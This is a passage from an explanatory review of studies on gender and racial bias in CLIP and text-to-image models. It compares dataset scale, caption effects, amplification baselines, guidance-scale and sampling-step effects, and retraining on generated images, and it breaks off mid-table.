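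The results depend heavily on those eight labels. The only inoffensive one is "human being", a phrase that people rarely put under a portrait, so a model that would have chosen "man" or "woman" must match the image to another label. OpenAI had already seen how much one label can matter when it added "child" to its own test. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that a synonym for "human being", or a different choice of models, could easily flip their results, but they argue that the harm was still hard to avoid when they followed the standard procedure. That is a fair warning to people who use these models, but three pairs of models are too few to establish a general law about data.

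The models in each pair also differ in how long they were trained. OpenCLIP's model names indicate that the LAION-2B versions saw 32 to 34 billion examples, counting repeats, while the LAION-400M versions saw about 13 billion over 32 passes through the dataset. Some of the change may come from the longer training.

### Accuracy for the worst-served group

The best evidence in favour of large datasets comes from *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, July 2026). It reports tests of how often a misleading cue causes errors in each of 194 models, trained on 24 datasets.

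In the easier test, CelebA, a model must decide whether a celebrity has blond hair. Gender is the misleading cue, because most of the blond people in the pictures are women, and models tend to do worst on blond men. In the harder test, UrbanCars, a model must decide whether a car is a city type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a pickup. Each picture shows a car pasted onto a city or country background, with an added object such as a traffic light or a cow. When a pickup appears on a city street beside a traffic light, both the background and the object point to the wrong answer.

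Sarridis and colleagues score each model by its *worst-group accuracy*. They group the pictures by correct answer and cues (four groups for CelebA, eight for UrbanCars), measure accuracy in each group and take the lowest. They then compare the scores with training data size and model size. In the table, 1 would mean that two rankings match exactly and 0 that they are unrelated.

| Rank correlation with | Ordinary accuracy (ImageNet) | Worst group, CelebA | Worst group, UrbanCars |
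|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Size of the model | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |

Models with more training data tended to do better on the worst-off group, even on UrbanCars, the harder test, where a bigger model did not help. Among models that differed only in size, the bigger ones gained an average of 2.6 points on ImageNet, a standard test of recognising objects, and lost an average of 4.2 points on UrbanCars. The UrbanCars results varied widely, with scores rising in 12 comparisons and falling in 13.

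Curation seemed to matter as well. Models trained on DFNDR-2B, a carefully filtered dataset, averaged 78.7% for the worst group on UrbanCars, while models trained on CommonCrawl-2.5B, which Sarridis and colleagues class as unfiltered, averaged 54.1%. They attribute the whole gap to curation, which is too strong a claim because the gap depends heavily on which models are averaged. Two small models trained on CommonCrawl-2.5B scored 69.2% and 70.8%, while three larger ones scored between 26.8% and 55.6%. Results were mixed for another pair of datasets, the filtered DataComp-1B and CommonPool-1B, which the paper calls unfiltered. Both scored 62.0% on UrbanCars, but on CelebA DataComp-1B scored 81.1% and CommonPool-1B scored 52.7%.

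### How both results can hold

For the small models, the two studies are consistent. Training on LAION-2B instead of LAION-400M raised ViT-B-32's worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars from 52.0% to 66.0%, and ViT-B-16's from 66.4% to 67.2%. The same two architectures also classified fewer men as criminals when trained on the larger dataset. On CelebA, one improved and the other got slightly worse.

For the remaining model, ViT-L-14, it matters what each test measures. Hair colour and car type are visible in the picture, so a model's answer can be right or wrong. Blond men are a small share of any scrape, but a model that has seen 5,000 of them will probably recognise blond hair on a man better than one that has seen 1,000, even if the share stays the same. A neutral portrait doesn't show whether someone is a criminal, so a model given a list of mostly insulting labels can only rely on associations,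 which a larger dataset may teach it more exactly. Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, found something similar in 43 CLIP models. Human-like judgments about traits that aren't visible in a face, such as trustworthiness, appeared only in the models trained on the largest dataset.

Dataset size also rarely changes alone, which complicates comparisons. LAION loosened its filter as it grew, while many of the large datasets in the 194-model comparison are newer and more heavily filtered. A clean test would train one architecture on random samples of different sizes from a single dataset, with the same filter and the same amount of training. Of the datasets discussed here, CommonPool, which comes in four sizes, is the closest to allowing this. Average worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars was 21.2% with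 13 million pairs, 40.7% with 128 million, 62.0% with 1 billion and 60.8% with 12.8 billion. Accuracy stopped improving after 1 billion pairs, although the models trained on each size weren't identical.

### A further test of the same two datasets

Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025), in *Data Matters Most*, also compared OpenCLIP models trained on LAION-400M and LAION-2B, using ViT-B-32 and ViT-L-14. They used about 11,000 face portraits and 4,934 photographs of people in everyday scenes. Besides crime labels, they tested unflattering words for two sides of personality, communion (roughly, warmth) and agency (roughly, drive). They measured the relative gap between groups. For example, if a model labels 12% of Black men and 8% of White men as criminals, the gap is (12 − 8) / 8 = 0.5.

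The paper reports that every measure got worse with the larger dataset, but its own results table shows that 14 of 24 comparisons got worse and 10 got better. The crime labels lean towards worse, with six of eight comparisons worsening. The other 16 comparisons split evenly, as they might by chance.

For ViT-L-14, the racial gap in crime labels grew on both sets of photographs, from 2.76 to 4.02 and from 2.18 to 4.64. However, the model gave crime labels to only 3% of the portraits, whether it was trained on LAION-400M or LAION-2B, and at that rate a gap of 4 can mean 5% of one group against 1% of another. In the test by Birhane and colleagues, the share of Black men that the same architecture labeled as criminals rose from 12% to 77%. The overall rise in crime labels disappears with different photographs and a different procedure, so the 77% reflects the test's eight labels as much as it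 reflects LAION-2B.

The source of the data sometimes mattered more than its size. When ViT-L-14 was trained on OpenAI's 400 million image-text pairs, the gap between men and women in crime labels on the portraits was 0.23. With 400 million pairs from LAION, the gap was 2.18, and with 2 billion it was 2.65.

Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, reached a similar conclusion after testing 131 CLIP models trained on 26 datasets. They measured how closely each model linked social groups with pleasant or unpleasant words and pictures. Dataset size had no significant effect on this bias, but the choice of dataset did. The most biased models were trained on the DFN datasets, whose makers use a neural network to select high-quality image-text pairs. These models' bias scores were about 0.6 standard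 deviations higher than those of models trained on CC12M, a smaller scrape whose makers replaced people's names with a generic word.

This complicates the idea that curation reduces bias, because DFN-5B did very well in the tests by Sarridis and colleagues, with 86.2% for the worst group on CelebA and 77.0% on UrbanCars. The same kind of filtering goes with fewer mistakes about blond men but stronger pleasant or unpleasant associations with social groups. The second finding is partly not about people, since Ghate and colleagues pooled those results with tests of whether a model associates flowers with pleasantness more than insects, as a better model should. But there is no particular reason to expect a filter that selects for accuracy to weaken a stereotype, and it may strengthen one, as Hong and colleagues suspect CLIP's filter does. These comparisons don't test balancing the data by gender,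 which is curation with a different aim.

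## Stable Diffusion and occupations: how much the model exaggerates its data

Training pushes a diffusion model to match its data. If 25% of the engineers in the training pictures are women, about 25% of the engineers it draws should be women too. Yet several teams have reported that Stable Diffusion's pictures are more skewed than its training data. The LAION-400M audit by Girrbach and colleagues doesn't settle whether the model exaggerates its data, because the audit's 60–70% figure doesn't measure how strong a model's stereotypes are. Balancing the data should balance the pictures if a model only copies its data, but if it amplifies imbalances, a small one left in the data could become a large one in the pictures.

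### Early reports compared the pictures with the workforce

Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion on ten occupations in *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (2022). They generated 100 pictures for each occupation, using the prompt "A photo of the face of" followed by its name, and compared the results with US labour statistics for 2021. Women are a slight majority of real flight attendants, but all 100 pictures of flight attendants looked female, as did all those of nurses and housekeepers. 99% of the generated software developers looked white, while 56% of software developers in the workforce are white.

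The race figures are rough because the team sorted every picture into one of three groups, White, Black or Asian, according to which group's average CLIP vector was closest to the picture's own. The gaps are still very large, and for cooks and chefs the model reverses the real pattern. In the United States a larger share of cooks than of chefs identify as white, but the model drew mostly non-white cooks and mostly white chefs. Bianchi and colleagues point out that chefs have more prestige and earn nearly twice as much as cooks.

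They called this "stereotype amplification". But the comparison can't show that the model exaggerated the stereotypes in its training data, because the web pictures it learned from may already have differed from the workforce in the same direction, as Google's image results do.

### Measuring amplification against the training data

Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, compared the pictures with the data instead. They tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, which both learned from the English part of LAION-5B, on 62 occupations from accountant to writer:

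1. For each occupation, they searched LAION for captions containing the word and drew a random sample of 500 pairs.
2. They generated 500 pictures for each occupation with each of four prompts: "A photo of the face of an engineer", "A portrait photo of an engineer", "A photo of an engineer smiling" and "A photo of an engineer at work". That makes 124,000 pictures per version.
3. They kept pictures, both real and generated, that showed a single face, and had CLIP label each one male or female. They dropped any picture for which CLIP gave its answer a probability below 90%. When seven people checked 200 pictures, CLIP agreed with their majority 98% of the time.

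The amplification for an occupation is then

A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|,

where G is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and T the percentage in the training pictures. Each term is a distance from an even split, so A is positive when the output is further from even than the data.

Seshadri and colleagues illustrate the formula with engineers. Women appear in 25% of the training pictures and 10% of the generated ones, which gives |10 − 50| − |25 − 50| = 40 − 25 = 15 percentage points of amplification. They then split the training pictures by whether the caption reveals the person's gender. Women are 40% of the engineers when it does and only 10% when it doesn't. The prompt doesn't mention gender either, so the second group is the fairer comparison. The model reproduces that group's share of women, so the amplification is |10 − 50| − |10 − 50| = 0.

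The full results are less consistent than this illustration. In the random sample, 20.6% of the engineers were women. With the "face" prompt, women made up 10.6% of the engineers generated by version 1.5 but only 2.6% of those generated by version 1.4. Even against a baseline of 10%, version 1.4 would exaggerate the underrepresentation of women by about 7 points.

### Captions mention the gender people don't expect

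Captions tend to leave out what a reader would assume. Someone who uploads a picture of a woman under a car may well write "female mechanic", but just "mechanic" if the picture shows a man. In the LAION sample, 68% of captions for female mechanics indicated gender through a word such as "woman", a pronoun or a first name, compared with 30% for male mechanics. Across all 62 occupations, the more women an occupation had, the less often captions for women in it indicated their gender (a correlation of −0.46).

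This habit is enough to open a wide gap between the two kinds of caption. Women made up 17.6% of the mechanics in the sample. Applying the two rates to 1,000 such pictures gives:

| Caption | Women | Men | Share of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveals gender | 120 | 247 | 33% |
| Doesn't reveal gender | 56 | 577 | 9% |
| All | 176 | 824 | 17.6% |

A diffusion model learns to associate images with whole captions. In an image captioned "female mechanic", the word "female" accounts for the woman's face, so the image does little to connect women with "mechanic" alone. The model learns what a mechanic looks like by default mainly from captions that don't indicate gender, and 91% of the images with those captions show men. With the "face" prompt, version 1.4 drew women for 1.6% of its mechanics. This amplifies the imbalance by 16 percentage points compared with all the captions, but by only about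 7 compared with those that don't indicate gender.

If this explanation is right, captions matter when developers add pictures to balance a dataset. A thousand new pictures captioned "female engineer" would raise the share of women among LAION's engineers but might hardly change what the model draws for "engineer". Captioning the same pictures "engineer" should change its drawings more. Seshadri and colleagues didn't train a model to test this, but they suggest rewriting captions to be more like the prompts people use.

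### Matching the captions to the prompts

Comparing LAION's images with the generated ones also partly means comparing different jobs. The LAION captions containing "president" mention the presidents of Planned Parenthood, a local business association and India's cricket board. When Stable Diffusion gets the word in a short prompt, it usually draws a head of state, often an American one. Many of the "teachers" in the captions teach guitar or percussion, while the generated ones stand in classrooms.

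To deal with this, the team used Sentence-BERT, a language model that turns sentences into vectors, to find the 500 captions closest in meaning to each prompt. The average similarity between captions and prompts rose from 0.39 to 0.70, where 1 is a perfect match. The new captions included "Picture of a teacher in the classroom" and "Official Portrait of President Ronald Reagan".

The table gives the average amplification in percentage points for each way of choosing the training pictures.

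| Captions used for comparison | Version 1.4, all prompts | Version 1.4, "face" prompt | Version 1.4, "portrait" prompt | Version 1.5, all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any that contain the occupation | 12.57 | 10.24 | 17.57 | 12.07 |
| Without gender words or names | 8.66 | 6.49 | 13.58 | 7.97 |
| Closest to the prompt | 6.76 | 3.59 | 12.62 | 6.01 |
| Closest to the prompt, without gender words or names | 4.35 | 1.11 | 8.72 | 3.59 |

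About two-thirds of the apparent amplification in version 1.4 disappears, and slightly more in version 1.5. The rows use the same model and differ only in the choice of training pictures.

Seshadri and colleagues also used the training captions as prompts, generating ten pictures for each. Average amplification fell to 0.68 points, largely because 59.5% of the captions reveal the person's gender and the model depicted that gender 98.4% of the time. For the captions that leave gender open, amplification was 2.05 points, which is a better estimate of what the model adds. This estimate may still be slightly low, because the model was trained on these captions and might do less well on new ones of the same type.

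A different experiment also suggests that image generators stay fairly close to their data. In *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained diffusion models on labelled photographs of celebrities and clothes, so they knew the make-up of the data. The models took no prompts, which removed any mismatch between prompts and captions. For attributes that are either present or absent, the share in the generated pictures differed from the share in the data by an average of 0.7 percentage points for the celebrities and 1 point for the clothes. For attributes that come in degrees, the differences were 3.3 and 4.7 points. Zhang and colleagues attribute these larger differences partly to the software that labelled the pictures. Many pictures lie close to its cut-off for such an attribute, so a slight change in appearance can change many labels. The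 models also ran without guidance, a setting that makes a generator follow its prompt more closely and produce less varied pictures.

### The amplification that remains

Matching the captions explains only part of the exaggeration. What remains is small enough to be chance for the "face" and "smiling" prompts, but not for "portrait" and "at work". It is largest for "portrait", at 8.72 points. The choice of prompt also makes a large difference for single occupations. In images from version 1.4, 59.3% of physicians "at work" were women, compared with 2.0% of physicians in a "portrait photo". For attorneys, the figures were 65.1% and 9.4%. The word "portrait" may lead the model to imitate official pictures of office-holders, most of whom have been men, but the study doesn't test this. A researcher who had tried only one of these prompts could have concluded that the model usually depicts attorneys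 as women, or that it usually depicts them as men, depending on the prompt.

The averages also leave out some of the largest changes. The formula only makes sense if the data and the output lean the same way, so the team excluded every occupation that switched sides. For version 1.4 and the "face" prompt, the published results show 14 of the 62 switching:

| Occupation | Women in the training pictures | Women drawn by version 1.4 ("face" prompt) |
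|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | 30.2% | 82.5% |
| Writer | 30.2% | 73.3% |
| Baker | 41.4% | 81.1% |
| Supervisor | 65.2% | 18.3% |
| Graphic designer | 52.8% | 11.8% |

Eight of the 14 went from mostly men to mostly women, and six went the other way. Surgeons moved by 52 points but don't count towards the average of 10.24. Some of these switches may come from mismatched captions, as with the presidents, but the team doesn't explain the five occupations that switched with every prompt in both versions. The 4.35 points are therefore the average exaggeration among occupations that kept their direction, not the typical distance between the data and the pictures.

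The matching could introduce errors. Sentence-BERT learned from human text, so it may place captions about men closer to "a photo of the face of an engineer" than captions about women. The matched captions would then overrepresent men, and the amplification would look smaller than it is. The team mentions this risk, and chose Sentence-BERT over CLIP so that at least the selection wouldn't share the biases of Stable Diffusion's own text encoder. Nobody outside OpenAI can check how much of the remaining skew comes from that encoder, because its training data are private.

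Using a different baseline, Friedrich and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion did amplify bias. They picked LAION pictures by how well the images matched the prompt rather than by words in the caption. Zhang and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive because the result depends on the baseline. *How I Met Your Bias* (2025), which examines how generation settings change the share of women among generated lawyers, avoids a LAION baseline because captions and prompts differ so much.

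Seshadri and colleagues show convincingly that the usual comparison overstates amplification, but they don't claim that it vanishes. Their result explains where much of the skew comes from, but users still see all of it because they mostly don't write prompts in the style of LAION captions. Given the prompt "A photo of the face of a programmer", Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced pictures of women 0.2% of the time, while 23% of the training pictures of programmers showed women.

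### The same pictures against the workforce

Comparing the model's pictures with its training data helps a developer find out where a skew arises and whether to change the training pictures, the captions or the model. Comparing them with the workforce shows whether they give users a false impression of who does a job. The two comparisons can give very different results, as the table shows for a few occupations. It combines Seshadri and colleagues' figures for version 1.4 and the "face" prompt with US workforce shares for 2023, as listed in Gupta and Brown's *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026). The last two columns give the amplification relative to each baseline, with the training-data baseline calculated from all the captions.

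| Occupation | Women in the workforce | Women in the LAION pictures | Women drawn | Amplification of the data | Amplification of the workforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 16% | 20.6% | 2.6% | 18.0 | 13.4 |
| Mechanic | 4% | 17.6% | 1.6% | 16.0 | 2.4 |
| Chief executive | 31% | 15.0% | 2.6% | 12.4 | 28.4 |
| Scientist | 48% | 33.4% | 25.7% | 7.7 | 22.3 |
| Teacher | 74% | 63.0% | 75.8% | 12.8 | 1.8 |
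| Pilot | 9% | 30.4% | 34.7% | −4.3 | −25.7 |

Women make up a far larger share of mechanics in LAION than in American garages, so the model's output is still close to reality after it exaggerates the data's male skew by 16 points. Among chief executives, women's share in LAION is already half their real share, and the model then removes most of the rest. A developer who corrected only the model's amplification would still have a dataset in which 85% of chief executives are men.

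Comparisons with workforce figures also depend on how occupations are grouped and which country the figures come from. "Scientist" covers both physicists, about 20% of whom are women, and psychologists, about 75% of whom are, and a picture of a "scientist" could show either. *The Digital Mirror* (2025) sorts jobs by gender balance using Finnish statistics, and notes that some would fall into a different group elsewhere. But the choice of country can't explain the large gap between two image generators on the jobs it classes as gender-balanced, where Ideogram drew women 48.4% of the time and OpenAI's DALL·E 3 only 3.2%.

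### Newer generators and the pull towards men

The widest comparison with the workforce is *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025), by some of the same researchers as the LAION-400M audit. They tested five open generators, including three later versions of Stable Diffusion, on every occupation in the US labour statistics. They generated 200 pictures per occupation, starting each prompt with a neutral phrase such as "a person" or "a colleague". The statistics give the share of women for 365 of the occupations, of which 187 are majority male and 178 majority female.

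The table shows how often each generator enlarged the majority's share, calculated from the study's results.

| Generator | Jobs with mostly men | Jobs with mostly women |
|---|---|---|
| Flux | 86% | 61% |
| Flux-Schnell | 88% | 63% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 85% | 53% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 79% | 42% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 82% | 41% |

The generators nearly always raised the share of men in men's jobs, and often raised it in women's jobs too. If they only exaggerated stereotypes, both columns would be high. The pattern suggests that they exaggerate existing skews and also lean towards men in general. These two effects add up in a job like engineering and partly cancel in a job like nursing.

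These percentages are shares of occupations, so they don't show how large each change was. The study also counts any fall in the majority's share as a reduction in bias, even if the pictures go past an even split. Women make up about 40% of American dentists, but three of the five generators drew dentists as women at least 70% of the time. By the study's definition, those three reduced the bias for dentists.

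Findings about occupations probably also overstate how skewed these models are in general. When prompts paired a person with an object, such as a pillow or a guitar, the shares of women formed a smooth distribution that peaked at about 40%. For occupations, the shares clustered near the extremes, and for many jobs the model generated only men.

Commercial generators also over-represent men. Contreras (2025), in *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models*, gave 13 of them 75 prompts each and had a language model judge whether the person in each picture was a man. In stereotypically male jobs, 93.0% of the pictures showed men, compared with 81.1% of the US workforce. In jobs with no strong stereotype the figures were 68.3% and 49.8%, and in stereotypically female jobs 22.5% and 17.0%. Contreras concludes that the models amplify stereotypes. This fits the male jobs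 but not the female ones, where the pictures were slightly closer to an even split than the workforce, and the largest gap is in the jobs with little stereotype to amplify. Contreras works for Aymara, whose testing software the study uses, and had language models look up the labour statistics. But a human check of 140 pictures agreed with the automatic labels 96% of the time.

The problem may not fade as models improve. Gupta and Brown generated 2,000 pictures with each of four Stable Diffusion versions and found that the pictures underrepresented women, relative to the US workforce, by an average of 27.1 percentage points in version 1.5, 27.6 in version 2.1, 31.2 in SDXL and 20.4 in version 3 Medium. The size of these gaps is doubtful, though. By their count, version 1.5 drew teachers as women no more than about a quarter of the time, while Seshadri and colleagues got between 58% and 87%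 from the same version, depending on the prompt. The two studies' prompts differ a little, but the more likely cause is that Gupta and Brown labelled gender with DeepFace, which also found more men than FairFace did in the LAION-5B audit. The comparison between versions is more reliable because DeepFace labelled all of them, and it shows no steady improvement.

Most commercial models can be compared only with the workforce, because the companies don't publish their training data. On identical prompts, the share of men in Contreras's test ranged from 46.7% for Runway's Gen-4 to 73.3% for Recraft V3. A strong skew is therefore avoidable, but the test can't show whether Runway trained on more balanced pictures, changed the model afterwards or rewrites its users' prompts.

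## Sampling settings and generated training images as sources of amplification

Matching captions to prompts removed about two-thirds of Stable Diffusion's apparent exaggeration, and some of the rest may come from the sampling settings. Anyone who asks for a picture of a lawyer also chooses, or accepts by default, how strictly the model follows the prompt and how many steps it takes to remove the noise. Both settings can change the share of men in the pictures while the training data and the weights stay the same. Skew could also build up over time, because people post generated pictures online, new scrapes collect them, and later models learn from them.

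### What the guidance scale does

At each step, a model like Stable Diffusion makes two guesses at the noise, one with the user's prompt and one with an empty prompt. The guidance scale, w, sets how far to move from the second guess towards the first, or past it:

guess used = ε(∅) + w · (ε(y) − ε(∅)),

where y is the prompt and ∅ the empty prompt. At w = 1 the empty-prompt guess cancels out, and the model follows the prompt just as it learned to in training. The default for Stable Diffusion 1.5 is 7.5, which multiplies the difference between the two guesses by seven and a half. (Some papers, including *How I Met Your Bias*, write the formula so that guidance is off at 0, and their values are one lower.) People use strong guidance because the pictures look better and fit the prompt more closely, although they also vary less.

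In an idealised version of the process, guidance makes the model draw a picture x with probability proportional to p(x) · p(y | x)^w. Here p(x) is how common the picture is among all pictures, and p(y | x) is how strongly it suggests the prompt. Raising the second term to a power favours pictures that look very much like an engineer over pictures that look somewhat like one. If the pictures differ only in gender, Bayes' rule gives

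odds of a man at scale w = M · (E / M)^w,

where M is the odds of a man among all pictures and E the odds among pictures of engineers. The table applies this to the two invented datasets from the first section, A and B, and to a third.

| Dataset | Men among all pictures | Men among engineers, also drawn at w = 1 | Drawn at w = 2 | Drawn at w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
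| B | 50% | 83% | 96% | 99% |
| C | 90% | 83% | 74% | 61% |

So guidance exaggerates whatever distinguishes engineers from the average picture, which may or may not be the gender of most engineers. In dataset A, engineers are no more male than anyone else, so guidance doesn't change the share of men. In dataset C, men are a large majority of engineers but an even larger majority of everyone else, so guidance increases the share of women. Real generators don't follow the formula exactly, and their gender shares usually shift much less than it predicts, but it helps explain the direction of the shift.

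*How I Met Your Bias* describes an experiment with handwritten digits in which each digit had its own background colour in 90% of the training pictures: red for 0, green for 1, and so on up to grey for 9. Grey is in the middle of the colour range, close to the average of all the backgrounds. Under strong guidance, the bright colours of the digits 0 to 5 became even more dominant, while the grey behind the 9 disappeared completely.

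### Tests with a known skew

The same team used only two digits, with red and green backgrounds, so that neither colour was closer to the average. They trained small diffusion models on datasets in which 90% or 99% of the backgrounds had the colour assigned to their digit, and counted how many generated pictures followed the pattern. The share was lower than in the training data when guidance was weak and higher when it was strong. The same trained model could therefore reduce or amplify the skew in its data, depending on a setting that the user controls.

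They report the same pattern for a set of faces in which most of the young people are women and most of the old people are men, but this evidence is weaker. The skew in the face data is 95% in the paper's text but 99.5% in the chart for the guidance test. If 97% of a model's faces were young women or old men, the model would have amplified the skew according to the first figure but reduced it according to the second. The digit data doesn't have this discrepancy, and software can identify the digits' background colours almost without error.

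In a later experiment, described in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a model on coloured digits, with the share coloured red rising evenly from 20% for one digit to 80% for another. With guidance off, the generated shares were about 2 percentage points from the training shares. The gap widened as guidance increased, and about two-thirds of that widening came between the two lowest settings. Lowering guidance a little from a high default will therefore probably not change the shares much, and the very low settings that would make a difference also degrade the picture.

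Kim and colleagues also steered one diffusion model with two classifiers in turn, which were trained on data with opposite skews. The model amplified bias in opposite directions. Because its weights were the same both times, the direction must have come from the guidance.

### Why guidance can favour men

Guidance may explain part of the general lean towards men that Girrbach and colleagues found in five open generators. Kim and colleagues compared the share of women at low and high guidance for 25 occupations, using four prompts for each. On FLUX.2, a 2025 generator, stronger guidance raised the share of men in 96.2% of the occupation-prompt combinations for jobs done mostly by men, but raised the share of women in only 39.6% of those for jobs done mostly by women. The difference was much smaller on Stable Diffusion 3, at 75.0% and 70.8%.

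On Stable Diffusion 3, combinations that started with more than about 61% women tended to gain women as guidance rose, and those that started below that tended to lose them. For FLUX.2, the threshold was 63%. In the idealised formula, this threshold is the share of women among all the model's pictures, so the result suggests that both generators draw mostly women when they have no prompt. Guidance moves pictures away from that average, so even a job where 55% of the pictures show women tends to shift towards men. As a check, the team shifted the empty prompt towards "male", and the thresholds fell to 52% for Stable Diffusion 3 and 50% for FLUX.2. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the threshold was below 50%, perhaps because LAION contains more men than women.

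But guidance accounts for a limited part of the total skew. Across 33 occupations, the share of women in FLUX.2's images varied by an average of 15.9 points between the lowest and highest settings. Adjusting the empty prompt for each occupation cut this to 8.4 points. After this adjustment, the share of women at each occupation's worst setting was still an average of 36 points from an even split.

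Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, also found skews that no guidance setting removed. They tested Stable Diffusion 1.5 with three prompts, using a faster stand-in model to predict how masculine CLIP would rate the pictures. Lawyers consistently scored as masculine and librarians as feminine, while scientists stayed near the middle. The prompts differed in more than the job (the lawyer was in "a portrait photo", the scientist in a laboratory with goggles), so the differences in scores can't all be attributed to the jobs.

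### More steps, more male lawyers

The number of sampling steps also affects the share of men in generated images. *How I Met Your Bias* tested Stable Diffusion 2.1 with the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer" and varied the number of steps from 6 to 250. The share of men rose from 94.9% to 98.7%, so women went from about one lawyer in 20 to about one in 77. The samples ranged from 5,990 pictures at 6 steps to 673 at 250, which was enough to rule out chance. A score that predicts which pictures people will like stopped improving early, while the share of men kept rising, so a user could take fewer steps and get slightly more women with little loss of quality.

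The experiment shows a change in skew but can't show whether it is amplification, because the team didn't measure what share of the lawyers pictured in LAION are men. If 97% of the comparable training pictures show men, the model goes from understating the skew to overstating it, but if 80% do, every setting amplifies it.

The researchers suspect that more steps produce more men because a model taking only a few large steps makes numerical errors early on. These errors would push some pictures towards rarer results, and later steps would clean up the pictures without undoing the change. If so, the results with many steps are closer to what the model learned, and the extra women at 6 steps come from inaccuracy.

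Their results for added randomness are harder to explain. Some generation methods add fresh noise along the way, and the team had expected this to produce more of the rare pictures, but it produced fewer. They now think most routes from noise to picture lead to the common type, so a random jump is more likely to land on one of those routes. In their small models, the number of steps mattered only when the method added noise. Stable Diffusion's share of men rose even without added noise, so the two explanations may apply to different models.

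### The first few steps

The timing of the noise also mattered. With the coloured digits, noise added at the very beginning or near the end had almost no effect on the skew. It had more effect in between, when the background colour was being settled. That colour could often be guessed while the digit was still a blur.

Dehdashtian, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025), in *OASIS Uncovers*, found that stereotyped features also appear early in the generation of pictures of people. They gave FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3 prompts such as "A photo of an Iranian person". At each step, they calculated the changes the model would have made for an old person and for a young one, then checked whether its actual change pointed from young towards old. They did the same for beards, gender, clothing and other features. In one picture of an Iranian person, age and the beard took shape within the first three steps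 and gender at the seventh, and none changed much after the twentieth.

The researchers also extended the model's first step in a straight line to see where it was heading. For "Iranian person" it was heading for a man with a turban and a beard, even in cases where the finished picture had neither. The finished pictures had them often enough: 69% of the Iranians drawn by Stable Diffusion 3 and 38% of those drawn by FLUX.1 wore a turban, against the paper's estimate of 0.2% for real Iranians. (Some of its other estimates are hard to believe, such as 50% of Mexicans wearing a sombrero.)

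Changing the people in a picture therefore requires intervening in the early sampling steps. Changes to the last steps can improve the skin and lighting, but who appears in the picture is already determined by then.

### Balanced data with guidance switched on

Suppose a developer corrects only the data, so that half of all the pictured engineers are women. With guidance off, a well-trained model asked for engineers should draw women about half the time. But people rarely turn guidance off, and if 61% of all the pictures show women, the idealised formula gives only 39% women among engineers at w = 2. Guidance would leave the share of women unchanged only if it were the same among engineers as in the whole dataset. The developer would therefore have to remove what the first section calls association bias, and correcting the count for one occupation at a time may not do that.

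Kim and colleagues suggest that efforts to rebalance training may have given Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.2 their female lean, which guidance then turns into a stronger lean towards men. This is a guess, since neither model's developer has published its data or training method.

Dehdashtian and colleagues raise a different objection, that there are too many combinations to balance. Men made up 93% of the doctors drawn by Stable Diffusion 2 and 78% of those drawn by Stable Diffusion 3, and the researchers suspect that the developers had balanced the data for doctors after public criticism. But when the prompt asked for an Indian doctor, Stable Diffusion 3's share of men rose to 98%, and for an Iranian doctor it was 100%. Nobody could collect enough pictures for every pairing of job and nationality, let alone add age or disability. The example doesn't prove that balancing fails to carry over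 to more specific prompts, because nobody outside the company knows whether it balanced the data.

There is also no known rule for choosing the right share. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for more research on what happens during training, lists this as an open problem. It argues that giving the training data the same share of women as labour statistics isn't enough to make a model's output match those statistics, and that no existing training method reliably does so.

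There is still reason to correct the data. In the lawyer test, even the most favourable number of steps gave 94.9% men. Changing the settings moved that figure by about four points, so a developer who wants a nearly even split will have to change something else. But a developer who reports that a model is balanced should say at which settings, and ideally test a range of them. Kim and colleagues tested a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that other researchers had fine-tuned for balance, and its results still shifted by an average of 19.3 points when they varied the guidance scale from 2.5 to 12.5.

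### Replacing photographs with generated pictures

If a generator exaggerates stereotypes and its images end up in the next scrape, each new model might be expected to be more biased than the last. In *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?*, Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024) tested the first round of this feedback loop.

The researchers used Stable Diffusion 1.5 to generate a new image for each caption of the 2.77 million images they could still download from Google Conceptual Captions. They then replaced 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or all of the original images at random and trained an OpenCLIP model on each mixture, repeating every run three times. They did the same with COCO, a smaller set of photographs with captions written by people, and used it to train two image-captioning models, ClipCap and one they call Transformer.

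For OpenCLIP they made 12 comparisons between groups. Some of these measured how often the model found the right picture for a caption, and others how tightly it clustered the pictures of one group or whether it matched "a photo of a person" more readily with some groups than with others. As the share of generated pictures grew:

- one gap widened steadily (between age groups, in finding the right picture);
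- three gaps narrowed steadily, two of them between men and women and one between age groups;
- one stayed the same (between lighter and darker skin);
- the other seven showed no clear trend.

For the captioning models, the team measured *leakage* by hiding words like "man" and "her" in a model's captions and having a classifier guess the person's gender from the remaining words. If the captions mention kitchens mostly for women, for example, the classifier will do well. The score is how much better the classifier does on the model's captions than on human-written ones, so a positive score means that the model amplifies the stereotypes in its training captions. The team calculated a similar score for skin tone and counted how often the model got the person's gender wrong.

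| Photographs replaced | ClipCap: gender leakage | ClipCap: skin-tone leakage | ClipCap: wrong gender | Transformer: gender leakage | Transformer: skin-tone leakage | Transformer: wrong gender |
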